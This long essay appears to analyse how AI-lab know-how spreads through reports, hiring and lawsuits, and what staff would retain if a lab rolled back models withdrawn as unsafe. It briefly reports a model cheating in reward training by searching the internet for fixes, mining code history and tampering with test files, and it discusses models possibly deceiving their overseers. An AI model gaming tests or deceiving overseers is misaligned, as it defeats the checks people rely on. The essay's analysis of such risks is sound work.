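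The team compared designs in small models of increasing size and calculated how much extra computing an old design would need to match a new one. Most gains were small, and one was only 3 percent. Over four generations, the gains added up to a design 69 percent more efficient than the first. A competitor that learned the final design from the report would get these gains without repeating the comparisons, but it would not get practice in making such comparisons.

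Microsoft also reported that one mixture of data looked clearly better in small models but turned out worse in large ones, because two of the mixture's best datasets were repetitive. Small models had too little capacity to memorise the repeated material, so the harm appeared only at a larger size. This is a serious obstacle to extending PaperRepro's success to frontier models, because an agent could reproduce every small experiment correctly and still choose the wrong data for the main run. Conventional papers tend to leave out this kind of failure, even though another team can avoid it after reading a few sentences about it.

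Microsoft is similarly frank about training with rewards. It turned real software changes into exercises in which the model had to fix a bug and pass hidden tests. The model searched the internet for the original fix, so the team cut off its access. It then looked for the fix in the code's saved history, so the team removed the later entries. When it tampered with the test files, the team made the grading software restore them before each test. An engineer who knew about these tricks could block them from the start, but would still need to notice new ones.

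Microsoft published an unsmoothed curve of the model's error during the main run, which shows sudden jumps. The run recovered from each one without intervention. OPT-175B had needed frequent manual restarts, so large runs may have become much easier to manage, although two runs by different companies can't establish a trend. Newer staff also can't learn how to rescue a failing run by reading about one that recovered on its own.

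Even a reader who followed Microsoft's description exactly would need comparable data. The team used public web archives and code, but also its own web crawl, and books and journals licensed from publishers. Some of the methods would be hard to learn from even if Microsoft shared every file. For example, the team used software to generate different instructions for the AI model that judged the quality of web pages, tested each version on about 2,000 human-labelled examples, and kept the one whose judgments matched the labels most often. An engineer could copy those instructions without knowing why they worked or how to change them for a different collection of pages.

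Microsoft also had a commercial reason to be open. It announced the model alongside a service that adapts its models to customers' private data, and a detailed account of careful training helps to sell that service. This gave the company more reason to describe problems it had solved than ones it hadn't, though it doesn't make the disclosures false. The report's value as a record of know-how will be clearer if another team tries to build a comparable model from it and publishes what it had to work out for itself.

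## Know-how that moves with employees and what the law can do about it

A laboratory that wants a competitor's know-how can hire the people who have it. AI companies pay experienced staff a great deal and sometimes sue when they leave, which suggests that these people take something valuable with them. It is harder to tell how much of that value is tacit knowledge rather than ordinary talent or information that could be written down.

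### Small teams that share what they know

Nathan Lambert's *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, published in Interconnects, draws on off-the-record conversations with leaders of frontier laboratories. The core language-modelling teams at these laboratories stay small even as the companies grow. A laboratory does only a few large pretraining runs a year, so somebody has to decide which improvements to the design and data go into each one. Lambert thinks it may be impossible to spread those decisions across more people. Companies can much more easily add staff to collect data or write evaluations.

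Lambert doesn't say how many people are on these teams. The core teams behind GPT-3 and OPT-175B were small, though current ones may well be larger. If a few dozen people understand how all the parts of a model fit together, a competitor could seriously harm their employer by hiring five of them.

Lambert also advises teams to work in one room where they can and to avoid information silos, because people need to build quickly on one another's successes. He admits that silos are partly inevitable "with the best employees holding so much know how". His informed opinion is that much of the know-how is in people's heads, but this includes facts that nobody has had time to record as well as skills that can't be written down.

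One of Lambert's own projects suggests that the unwritten facts can make up a large share of a team's know-how. Between July and November 2024, more than 20 people at the research institute Ai2 developed Tülu 3, a recipe for post-training public models, and evaluated about a thousand saved models. Lambert thinks that two to four focused engineers could apply the published recipe, and that advancing the state of the art takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. Most of the effort evidently went into finding out what worked, which a good report can pass on. The smaller team would still have trouble if it switched to a different base model, which Lambert says is harder than moving to a larger one.

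He also estimates that Tülu 3 would have taken about a month less if the team had worked on such projects all year, since starting up and managing a release both take time. A month is a small delay for a team that takes a break but stays together.

### What Meta's money bought

Meta tried to buy experience on a much larger scale. In mid-2025, after Llama 4 disappointed, it set up a superintelligence laboratory under Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI. Meta had just bought nearly half of Scale AI, a data company, for about $14 billion. Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, left OpenAI and became the new laboratory's chief scientist. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was not a neutral source, and Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, denied receiving such a bonus. But news reports put the pay package for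 Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on language models, at more than $200 million over several years.

A very able researcher can be worth these sums without knowing anything special about a competitor's methods, so they are not simply the price of tacit knowledge. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, someone whose judgement makes that computing 1 percent more productive is worth $100 million a year. Some of that judgement may come from practice on large training runs, and some from being unusually good at the subject. The new employer may also hope to learn explicit secrets or weaken a competitor, and a famous recruit makes it easier to attract others.

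OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) makes a related argument about two engineers it recruited from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI had suggested that OpenAI's generous offers were a reward for stealing secrets. OpenAI's lawyers replied that xAI had itself offered both men millions in cash and shares, and that the pay would be suspicious only if it exceeded what the engineers were worth without any secrets. Putting a price on tacit knowledge would require the same comparison, but nobody can observe what the market would pay the same person without their experience.

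Meta's new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and Meta said it could now match Llama 4's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing. The recruits' experience probably contributed to that. But methods improved across the field in the year between the two models, and Meta also rebuilt its training software, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the recruits' know-how. Before the hiring drive, Lambert wrote that Meta still seemed to be looking for a culture that would make the most of its talent. If he was right, Meta's problem was at least partly organisational, and new staff might or might not solve it.

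### The xAI lawsuits

Lawsuits should show more specifically what people take with them, because the company that sues has to say what it lost. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are turning to trade-secret law partly because other kinds of intellectual property protect little of their technology. xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, and OpenAI a month later. The second complaint named or described eight people who had left xAI for OpenAI that summer. The table is based on OpenAI's motion and a series of articles by a trade-secret lawyer, collected in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*.

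| Person | What xAI alleged | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li, engineer | He uploaded xAI's source code to a personal cloud account and copied it to his laptop | OpenAI withdrew its job offer |
| Jimmy Fraiture, engineer | He copied source code and other material to a personal device | By xAI's account he deleted the files while on paid leave, and he then joined OpenAI |
| A senior finance executive | He knew xAI's plans for data centres; a later version of the complaint said he took the expansion plan with him | He joined OpenAI in a job concerned with data centres |
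| Other former staff | They had had access to confidential information | They joined OpenAI |

The most serious allegations concern files. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI said that Li sold about $7 million of its shares, resigned three days later, and then admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present. The FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. Li has since refused to answer many of xAI's questions, saying that his answers could incriminate him.

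For the other staff, xAI could cite only what they had known. In its first complaint, it quoted the finance executive on the company's "secret sauce" but did not accuse him of downloading anything. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that he had been describing the data-centre team, not its plans. This was a shrewd reply, because a company cannot own a team the way it can own a plan. It also fits Lambert's view that the best know-how is in people.

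However, the suits are a biased sample of what moved, because copying a file leaves a record on a company laptop and remembering how a colleague fixed a failing training run does not. xAI's lawyers concentrated on what they could document, so the prominence of source code in the case doesn't show that the code was worth more than the engineers' experience.

### What the judge ordered and what she dismissed

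Judge Rita Lin's order against Li shows that when a court believes someone has taken files, it may restrict that person's work as well as secure the files. US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required him to hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, return any papers, and list every place where he had kept xAI's information. It also barred him from taking any role in generative AI at a competitor, or discussing the subject with a competitor's staff, until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted.

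The order also forbade Li to use that information, which could include anything he remembered. But the ban on working for a competitor depended on deletion, which makes sense only for copies, because no examiner can confirm that a person has deleted a memory. Once the copies were deleted, Li could in principle have joined OpenAI with everything he had learned as one of xAI's first engineers.

In February 2026 Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI itself but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. She accepted that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", as Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* quotes her, but found no plausible claim against OpenAI. The complaint described what the engineers did before they joined OpenAI but did not connect the company to those actions. The restraining order xAI had won earlier also weakened its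 case, because it had kept Li out of OpenAI and he never had the chance to use xAI's code there.

xAI then added an allegation that comes closer to tacit knowledge: that OpenAI had encouraged a new employee to discuss his work at xAI. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time without permission to amend it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her finding that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Much of the laser builders' knowledge spread through this kind of conversation. If the ruling stands, an AI company in California can ask a recruit what the last job was like, provided it does not solicit secrets.

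The ruling could still be overturned, because xAI appealed in July to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. On the same day, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. She can grant the request only if she finds that xAI sued in bad faith.

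Days earlier, Apple had brought its own suit against OpenAI, over designs for consumer devices. It alleges that OpenAI's chief hardware officer, a former Apple executive, told Apple staff to bring designs and prototypes to their job interviews for "show and tell". OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. If Apple's account is true, OpenAI's interviewers wanted to see and handle things that a candidate could have described from memory, much as the Glasgow physicists needed to see how much grease to put on a thread. Apple also says in its filing that more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI, which would be a large transfer of experience even if none of them had brought anything.

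### Proving that a secret reached a model

A company that survives the first stage of such a case still has to show that its competitor used the secret. Beck Reed Riden's articles compare AI with older technologies, where courts could often infer use from the product. In one software case, a competitor's program had the same odd bugs as the original. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, an expert testified that a start-up could not have developed its car's abilities independently in the ten weeks after an employee left the plaintiff. The start-up had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place, which was the position the plaintiff's code was designed for.

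A language model contains few clues of that sort. Its developers can't fully explain how its abilities arise, so an outsider is unlikely to be able to trace one of them to a stolen file. Unexpected speed is also a poor clue, because the whole field is improving quickly and a fast team, like DeepSeek's, may simply be skilled.

Anyone checking that a laboratory was not repeating an accelerated run after a rollback would face the same difficulty. Inspectors might see a new model arrive sooner than expected, but they could not tell from the model whether its makers had kept forbidden logs, remembered the main results or had a good idea of their own.

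### What the law makes of memory

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. It does not include the general skill that people acquire by doing their jobs. The information need not be written down. In 2008 the Supreme Court of Ohio held that a client list could be a trade secret even when a former employee had only memorised it. An engineer who remembers the exact data mixture used to train an unreleased model may therefore have no right to use it elsewhere, though the ability to find a good mixture quickly would normally count as general skill.

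In practice, trade secret law leaves most tacit knowledge unprotected. Courts increasingly expect a company to identify its secret with "sufficient particularity", meaning in enough detail for the other side to know what it is accused of taking. A company can't do that for something its own engineers can't describe. Its legal claim is therefore weakest for the know-how that is hardest to put into words, which is also the hardest to copy.

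When two companies share confidential information for a joint project, they may agree to a residuals clause, which lets each side's staff use whatever they remember unaided, usually on condition that they did not memorise it on purpose. Without such a clause, anyone who had seen the partner's plans might risk a lawsuit by working on a similar product. Companies accept these clauses because they know that people cannot separate what they learned from a partner from what they learned elsewhere.

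Some American courts apply the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets a judge keep someone out of a job in which they could hardly avoid using a former employer's secrets, even if they have taken nothing and intend no harm. In the best-known case, a federal appeals court in 1995 upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager from starting work at Quaker Oats for about five months. He knew PepsiCo's plans for the coming year, which would be worth much less once the year was under way.

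California rejects this doctrine. A state appeals court reasoned in 2002 that it would turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes, agreements not to work for a competitor, which the state refuses to enforce. The federal trade-secret law that xAI used against OpenAI also limits judges, who can put conditions on a person's new job when there is evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, but not merely because of what the person knows.

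Non-competes keep former employees away from competitors for a fixed time, which avoids the question of what they remember. Courts in many places, including Britain, will enforce reasonable ones. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year while continuing to pay them. Garden leave, which is paid leave before a job ends, works in much the same way. xAI had put Fraiture on garden leave, though he started at OpenAI only about a month after the alleged copying.

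By the end of a year-long non-compete, much of what a researcher knew about current methods would be public or obsolete, but their judgement about how to run experiments would probably fade much less. A non-compete therefore protects a laboratory's latest results better than it protects the skill that produced them, and it removes neither from the researcher's memory. Even South Africa's injunction against its former weapons staff could only forbid them to reveal what they knew.

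### Containing know-how around a rollback

Trade-secret law would also be poorly suited to a rollback because the right to sue belongs to the company. The company could sue someone who took the methods of an accelerated run to a competitor, but the law would not stop the company from repeating the run with its own staff or selling the methods to somebody else. A government that wanted to contain the know-how would need separate powers.

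The laboratory could do more to protect itself by limiting what each person sees. It has to do this before or during the run, because it cannot take back what staff have already read. Lambert thinks large organisations can separate groups whose work does not need to be designed together, such as those developing training methods and those preparing versions of a model for customers. This suggests that limits between such groups would disrupt the work least. Separating the people who choose the design from those who choose the data would do much more harm. In an accelerated run, AI systems could pass information between the groups, so keeping the staff apart could cause less delay than it does today.

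But the people checking those systems would then see less too. Someone who saw only the final scores would probably have missed the cheating that Microsoft's engineers caught during training. If each person could inspect only one part of an accelerated run, everyone might miss a fault that showed up only when two parts were compared. Only the AI systems would have access to the whole run, which is worrying because a rollback would be considered on the grounds that they may be unsafe.

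After the rollback, the laboratory could move the staff to other work. Their skills would fade slowly, and the team would lose some of its ability to work together, but they would remain under contract and away from competitors. However, they might leave, because researchers who have just worked on the most exciting project of their careers may not want to spend two years on customer support tools. In California, a competitor could hire them immediately, so reassignment could spread the know-how it was meant to contain. It would also take people away from safety work that needs them, since those who trained the withdrawn models are best placed to work out what went wrong.

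Restricting access to the logs is easier to reverse than deleting them. A laboratory could seal its records, let a few investigators read them, and note who opened what. If it wanted to destroy any of them, the order against Li suggests a sensible sequence. Li had to surrender the files rather than delete them himself, so that an examiner could establish what he had before removing it. An outside examiner could do the same for the records of an accelerated run, but would then have seen them. Destroying the records before they were examined might be illegal if the laboratory was facing a lawsuit in which they could be evidence.

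Sealed logs would also be less useful for research. A safety team studying how a dangerous ability emerged might need records from hundreds of experiments, and would not always know in advance which ones. Other laboratories that might be about to make the same mistake would learn only what the laboratory with the sealed logs chose to publish.

### Watching the staff

AI companies are already restricting access for a different reason, the fear of spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs. Between January and mid-November 2026, Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence (detecting and stopping espionage), up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from 9 the year before, and the chipmaker Nvidia had hired 16. Most of the salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000.

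These are small numbers for companies of this size, and some of the increase may only reflect their growth. But the companies have also restricted access to parts of their offices. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI closes off some areas with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta's superintelligence laboratory has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own employees.

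In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for planting a listening device in a company conference room, and the Justice Department alleged that he had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Whoever wanted the recordings presumably expected the discussions to include things that the documents did not. Security staff can search for microphones, but they have much less power over an engineer who sits in the same meetings for two years and then lawfully accepts a job elsewhere.

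Security staff who watch for spies can also discourage whistleblowers, since spies and whistleblowers may both copy documents or talk to outsiders without permission. Lawsuits can also discourage whistleblowers. When xAI asked to pause its case against OpenAI for six months to investigate further, OpenAI called this an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). As the defendant, OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but an engineer who had watched the dispute might well hesitate before keeping evidence of a safety problem.

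Raising concerns inside a company can be risky too. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a suit by Devin Kim, an engineer who says xAI dismissed him shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. In a laboratory that strictly limits what employees know about each other's work, fewer colleagues could confirm such a complaint. American trade-secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or the government to report a suspected violation of the law. An engineer who suspected a laboratory of secretly rebuilding a withdrawn system would be protected only if rebuilding it might be illegal.

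## What staff would retain from watching an accelerated AI run

There are no public reports of a laboratory withdrawing its newest models after an accelerated run and telling its staff to continue with an older one. Any estimate of what those staff would still know has to start from how laboratories work today. It can also draw on experiments with people who watched a skill without practising it, or who got used to AI help and then had to work without it.

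### How much of the work people still do

In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reported from the same filing that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. People can't read code 45 times as fast as they did in 2024, so much of the code presumably gets little human attention. But the volume of code is a poor measure of research, and AI systems may write long programs where an engineer would have written short ones.

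The figures for research are lower. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's model research and development in August, up from almost none in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude collaborated on about 90 percent of the work, meaning it did large parts under close human direction. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the time. These figures, introduced in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, are rough because they rely on ratings by the company's own models.

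People still led most of Anthropic's research in August, so the company had not yet reached an accelerated run. METR, an outside evaluator, reached a similar conclusion in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company expects a much sharper acceleration soon.

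For now, people mostly still decide what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool. In a typical session, the user made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a user knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. The users came from many occupations, so the results are only a rough guide to researchers.

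Research planning may not stay a human speciality for long. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with its researchers' choices at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

A laboratory could ask its staff how much they still understand. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, along with 53 long interviews, and found both hope and concern about how AI was changing their work. That survey came before almost all of the growth in work that Claude leads. A newer one would still record only what people believe they understand, which can be very different from what they can do.

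### Watching and overconfidence

*Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) measured that difference. Participants watched a short video of someone performing a skill, either once or 20 times in a row. Some then predicted how well they would perform the skill, and others tried it. In two of the experiments, the same people did both.

| Task | Predicted after 1 viewing | Predicted after 20 | Actual after 1 viewing | Actual after 20 |
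|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing one dart (0–100 points) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalking (strangers' rating, 1–10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze on a computer (0–100%) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

The extra viewings raised people's predictions in all three tasks. They made no statistically significant difference to what people could do.

The effect seems to come from being able to follow the steps. In one experiment, 400 people watched a man pull a tablecloth from under a set of dishes. Watching 20 times made people feel they had learned more than watching once, but only if they could see his hands. In the last experiment, visitors to a Chicago museum watched a juggler 20 times. Some then held the juggling pins for a minute without throwing them, and their rating of how much they had learned fell from 3.1 to 2.2 on a seven-point scale. Others explained in writing how the juggler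 did it, and their ratings hardly changed.

In a debriefing after a rollback, staff might write an account of how the AI systems achieved a result and remain just as confident that they could achieve it themselves. Spending an afternoon trying to rebuild it would probably correct their overconfidence.

Throwing darts is very different from machine learning, though. Kardas and O'Brien tested beginners on a single attempt, minutes after they had watched one clip repeatedly. They acknowledged that watching might help people learn faster once they started to practise, but did not test this. They also noted that people more readily rehearse an action in their minds while watching it if they have done it before, so an experienced researcher might gain much more from watching than these beginners did. The illusion may also be weaker in a laboratory because AI staff mostly read reports and charts.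 In the opening experiment, with about 1,000 people, spending longer on written instructions for the tablecloth trick did not make readers noticeably more confident.

### Programmers who learned with an AI assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied work much closer to what an AI laboratory does. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a package for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half had an AI assistant that would write both programs in full if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI help.

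The group with the assistant finished slightly sooner on average, though the difference could easily be chance, and scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. (Shen and Tamkin describe this as 17 percent, but it is closer to 15 percent of 27.) The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how.

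How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four programmers who let it write everything were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39 percent. Two others also let it write the code but then questioned it until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. Four who repeatedly asked it to find or check for errors took 31 minutes and scored 24 percent. The groups were tiny and the participants chose their own methods, so those who asked good questions may already have been better learners.

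In a post on his software blog, *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke accepted that people learn less when they delegate but criticised other parts of the study. About half of the AI group had spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code. Excluding these participants, the AI users were about 25 percent faster. He also objected that the assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already an old model.

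Goedecke also objects that people who work faster get more chances to learn. A programmer who learns 75 percent as much from each task, but completes twice as many, learns 1.5 times as much overall. By the same arithmetic, if watching an AI experiment taught someone a twentieth as much as doing one, a person who watched 1,000 would learn as much as a person who did 50, but not the same things. The observer would have a broad sense of what tends to work, while the person who did the experiments would be much better at finding out why one had failed.

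Long experience might not protect AI staff from this effect. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, those without the assistant scored higher on average at every level of experience, including seven years or more. AI staff would know the older methods well, but anything the AI systems invented during the run would be as new to them as Trio was to those programmers. Shen and Tamkin expected people to learn even less from agents, because users would spend less time working out what to ask. But their quiz came right after about half an hour's work, and a run lasting months would give staff many more chances to catch up.

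### Endoscopists who went back to working without AI

Medicine offers a closer parallel to a rollback, because some doctors have used an AI tool for months and then worked without it. The result that Chuma and colleagues cited comes from Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, but the doctors still performed some examinations without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of 795 unassisted examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months afterwards.

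A fall of that size would worry any hospital, but the study only compared two periods. According to the review, differences in patients or season may have contributed to the fall.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI help. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

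| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors' figure looks higher at the end than at the start, but the difference disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for the mix of patients. The experienced doctors hardly changed. The trial found neither a loss of skill nor the gain the researchers had expected. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the software was pointing them out, then returned to roughly their old performance, so months of seeing the polyps pointed out had apparently taught them little that lasted.

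The trial can't rule out a small effect in either direction. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final stage, and all 13 went through the stages in the same order. The trial also used a slightly different measure from the Polish study. It counted polyps above a certain size, while the Polish study counted precancerous growths.

In both countries, the doctors still steered the instrument and inspected the bowel themselves, so they kept practising most of the skill. Staff in an accelerated run might stop doing the underlying work altogether. The lack of decline in Norway may therefore not apply to them, and the lack of learning is probably more relevant.

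### Where the know-how would be after a rollback

These studies suggest that staff would keep some kinds of know-how much better than others. The table shows where each kind would probably be.

| Know-how | In people | In logs and code | In the withdrawn models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which ideas worked | The main ones | Nearly all, if the agents recorded their results | Also here, but rarely the only copy |
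| Exact settings | A few | Nearly all | Rarely the only copy |
| Why an idea worked | Where somebody asked and checked the answer | Some explanations, which may be wrong | Possibly more than anyone asked for |
| Judgement about faults | Strong for older methods, weak for new ones | Past faults and their fixes | Most of it, for new methods |
| Directing AI systems | Most of it, though adapted to newer models | Instructions that worked before | Little |

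Staff would retain their skill at directing AI systems better than their other skills, because they would use it every day of the run. They might still need to adjust it if they went back to an older model. Someone used to giving a newer model one general instruction would have to break the same job into smaller parts for the older one and check each part. Staff had worked this way before the run, so they would probably relearn it quickly.

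The third column covers "tacit machine knowledge", a term that *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2026) uses for patterns that a trained model can act on but nobody can state as rules. The paper's example is Giuseppe, an AI system that NotCo, a food company founded in Chile, uses to imitate animal products with plants. Giuseppe once proposed a milk containing dill, which came out green. It later helped the company's chefs find an equally odd combination that worked, pineapple and cabbage.

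If NotCo lost its AI system, Giuseppe, tomorrow, it would still have its milk product, since the ingredients are printed on the label. Its chefs, who made and tasted more than 100 of Giuseppe's recipes a month in 2021, would also keep whatever they learned from that work. The company would lose Giuseppe's ability to suggest new and unlikely combinations of ingredients. AI research staff would be in a weaker position than the chefs if agents had run the experiments and judged the results as well as proposing the ideas.

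Chatterji, who is also OpenAI's chief economist, and his colleagues stress that this kind of knowledge is easy to move, because anyone with a model's weights can copy everything in them at once. For the same reason, it does not fade. A laboratory that kept the withdrawn weights in secure storage would have lost nothing permanently, because it could load them again. Deleting every copy would come closer to unlearning than anything a laboratory can do to its staff, though someone could still distil part of the models' ability from saved outputs.

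Before withdrawing the models, a laboratory could also have them write down some of this know-how. *Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026) tested a library of written advice that AI agents had built up from programming tasks. Two other models got better results when given the library, even though it was no longer being updated. An older model could gain some of a newer one's skill in the same way, if it was capable enough to follow the advice.

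Agents may not write such notes unless someone requires them to. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an agent training other models could consult a small library of advice that the experimenters had condensed from 908 documents. On a set of hard mathematics problems, it consulted the library about 60 times per run. It never added an entry in any run, although one of the existing entries explained how to. When a person guided its first decision, it consulted the library only about twice. That small amount of human judgement may have spared it a lot of searching.

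### Ten useful ideas out of two hundred

Simple facts can be more useful than skill. Suppose the AI systems in an accelerated run tested 200 ideas for improving a model, each with five possible settings, for a total of 1,000 trials. Ten of the ideas worked, each at only one setting. After the rollback, the staff want those ten improvements back, and we assume for now that they can run any trial as well as the AI systems could.

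| What the staff remember | Trials needed | Ideas recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Up to 1,000 | 10 |
| The names of all ten ideas | 50 | 10 |
| All ten names and their settings | 10 | 10 |
| Five of the names | 25 | 5 |
| Five of the names, followed by a search for the others | Up to 1,000 | 10 |

Remembering the names of the ten useful ideas removes 95 percent of the work. A more skilled team that has forgotten the names but needs only half the effort per trial could still need as much effort as 500 ordinary trials, ten times what the less skilled team that remembers them needs. Anyone with a numbered list of the 200 ideas could record the ten useful numbers and their settings on the back of a business card.

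Staff who remember the names of five of the ten ideas that worked can recover half of the improvements in 25 trials, which might be all they want. To find the other five, they would have to search the remaining 195 ideas, which could take up to 975 more trials. If they knew that exactly ten ideas had worked, they could stop after finding the tenth, but testing in random order would still take about 817 more trials on average. If they also remembered 100 of the ideas that failed, they could skip those and reduce the maximum from 975 trials to 475.

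Anthropic evidently thinks facts about its research are valuable to others. It had the right to remove confidential material from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. It said the information it removed "could accelerate other AI developers". The material would have appeared in a written report, so it must have consisted of things people could state, such as results and numbers. A company has reasons to remove too much, so the removals don't show how much any single fact was worth.

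### When staff can't build the ideas themselves

The example assumed that anyone who could name an idea could also carry it out. That is reasonable for a change to one number, but much less so for a new method that AI systems invented, named and programmed. The method's name would also be useless if nobody remembered what it referred to.

If an engineer needs three weeks to turn each idea into working code, the ten good ideas would take 30 weeks, compared with 600 weeks for all 200. Knowing the names of the good ideas still saves 95 percent of the work, but 30 weeks is a long time if the AI systems originally built everything in a few days.

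Some attempts would also fail. If the staff had an 80 percent chance of getting each idea to work, they would recover eight of the ten on average, provided the ideas were independent. If each idea built on all the ones before it, a single failure would block all the later ones, so the staff would recover only about 3.6 ideas on average and have about an 11 percent chance of getting all ten. The agent in the speedrunning experiments had this problem.

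Knowing that an idea had worked would encourage people to persist with it, as the Glasgow group did with sapphire, but they might persist for too long. The idea might have worked only because of another change the AI systems had made, and a team that had forgotten that change could spend months on a method that no longer worked.

Saved code removes most of these difficulties. If the laboratory kept working programs for the ten ideas, staff could run them again without being able to write them, and agents are already good at running existing research code. Staff would need the missing skill only if something broke or they wanted to change the method. Restricting access to the code is therefore far more important for preventing a repeat than worrying about what engineers remember.

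### Starting again from the same checkpoint

The case that observers would keep what they need is strongest if the laboratory returns to the model that began the run, because it has already succeeded once from that starting point. Staff would have the same tools as before and better information, since the first time they and the model had to find the useful ideas among hundreds. Even staff who had learned no new skills should be able to repeat the run faster, unless they had lost some of their original skills. They would be much better placed than the British veterans who wrote their manual from memory.

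Those who doubt that the staff could reproduce the results can reply that the older model did only the first part of the run. Later models did the rest, each with the help of the one before. Some of the later methods might not work without those models, for instance if one of them had written the training examples or graded the answers. The staff might remember such a method perfectly but have no model capable of carrying it out. They would have to recreate the intermediate models in order, and would eventually arrive at something like the models that the laboratory had withdrawn as unsafe. A laboratory that wanted the benefits without the danger would have to develop its models differently, and its staff's memories of the original run would be a less reliable guide.

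The reason for the rollback also affects how much staff could trust what they had kept. If the laboratory withdrew its models because they might be deceiving people, the code, logs and explanations those models had written would be suspect. Staff would have to check them, as the Soviet physicists checked the stolen American calculations. Some errors would be easy to find. In the example, a false name on the list of ten would show up as a failure within five trials. A hidden flaw in a program that otherwise worked well would be much harder to find.

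A pause would avoid several of these problems. Anthropic has said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to The Decoder. If a laboratory stopped training new models but kept its current ones, staff could go on questioning them about their methods. After a rollback, staff could no longer ask the questions they had missed. Keeping the models for this purpose would make sense only if the laboratory could trust their answers or check them.

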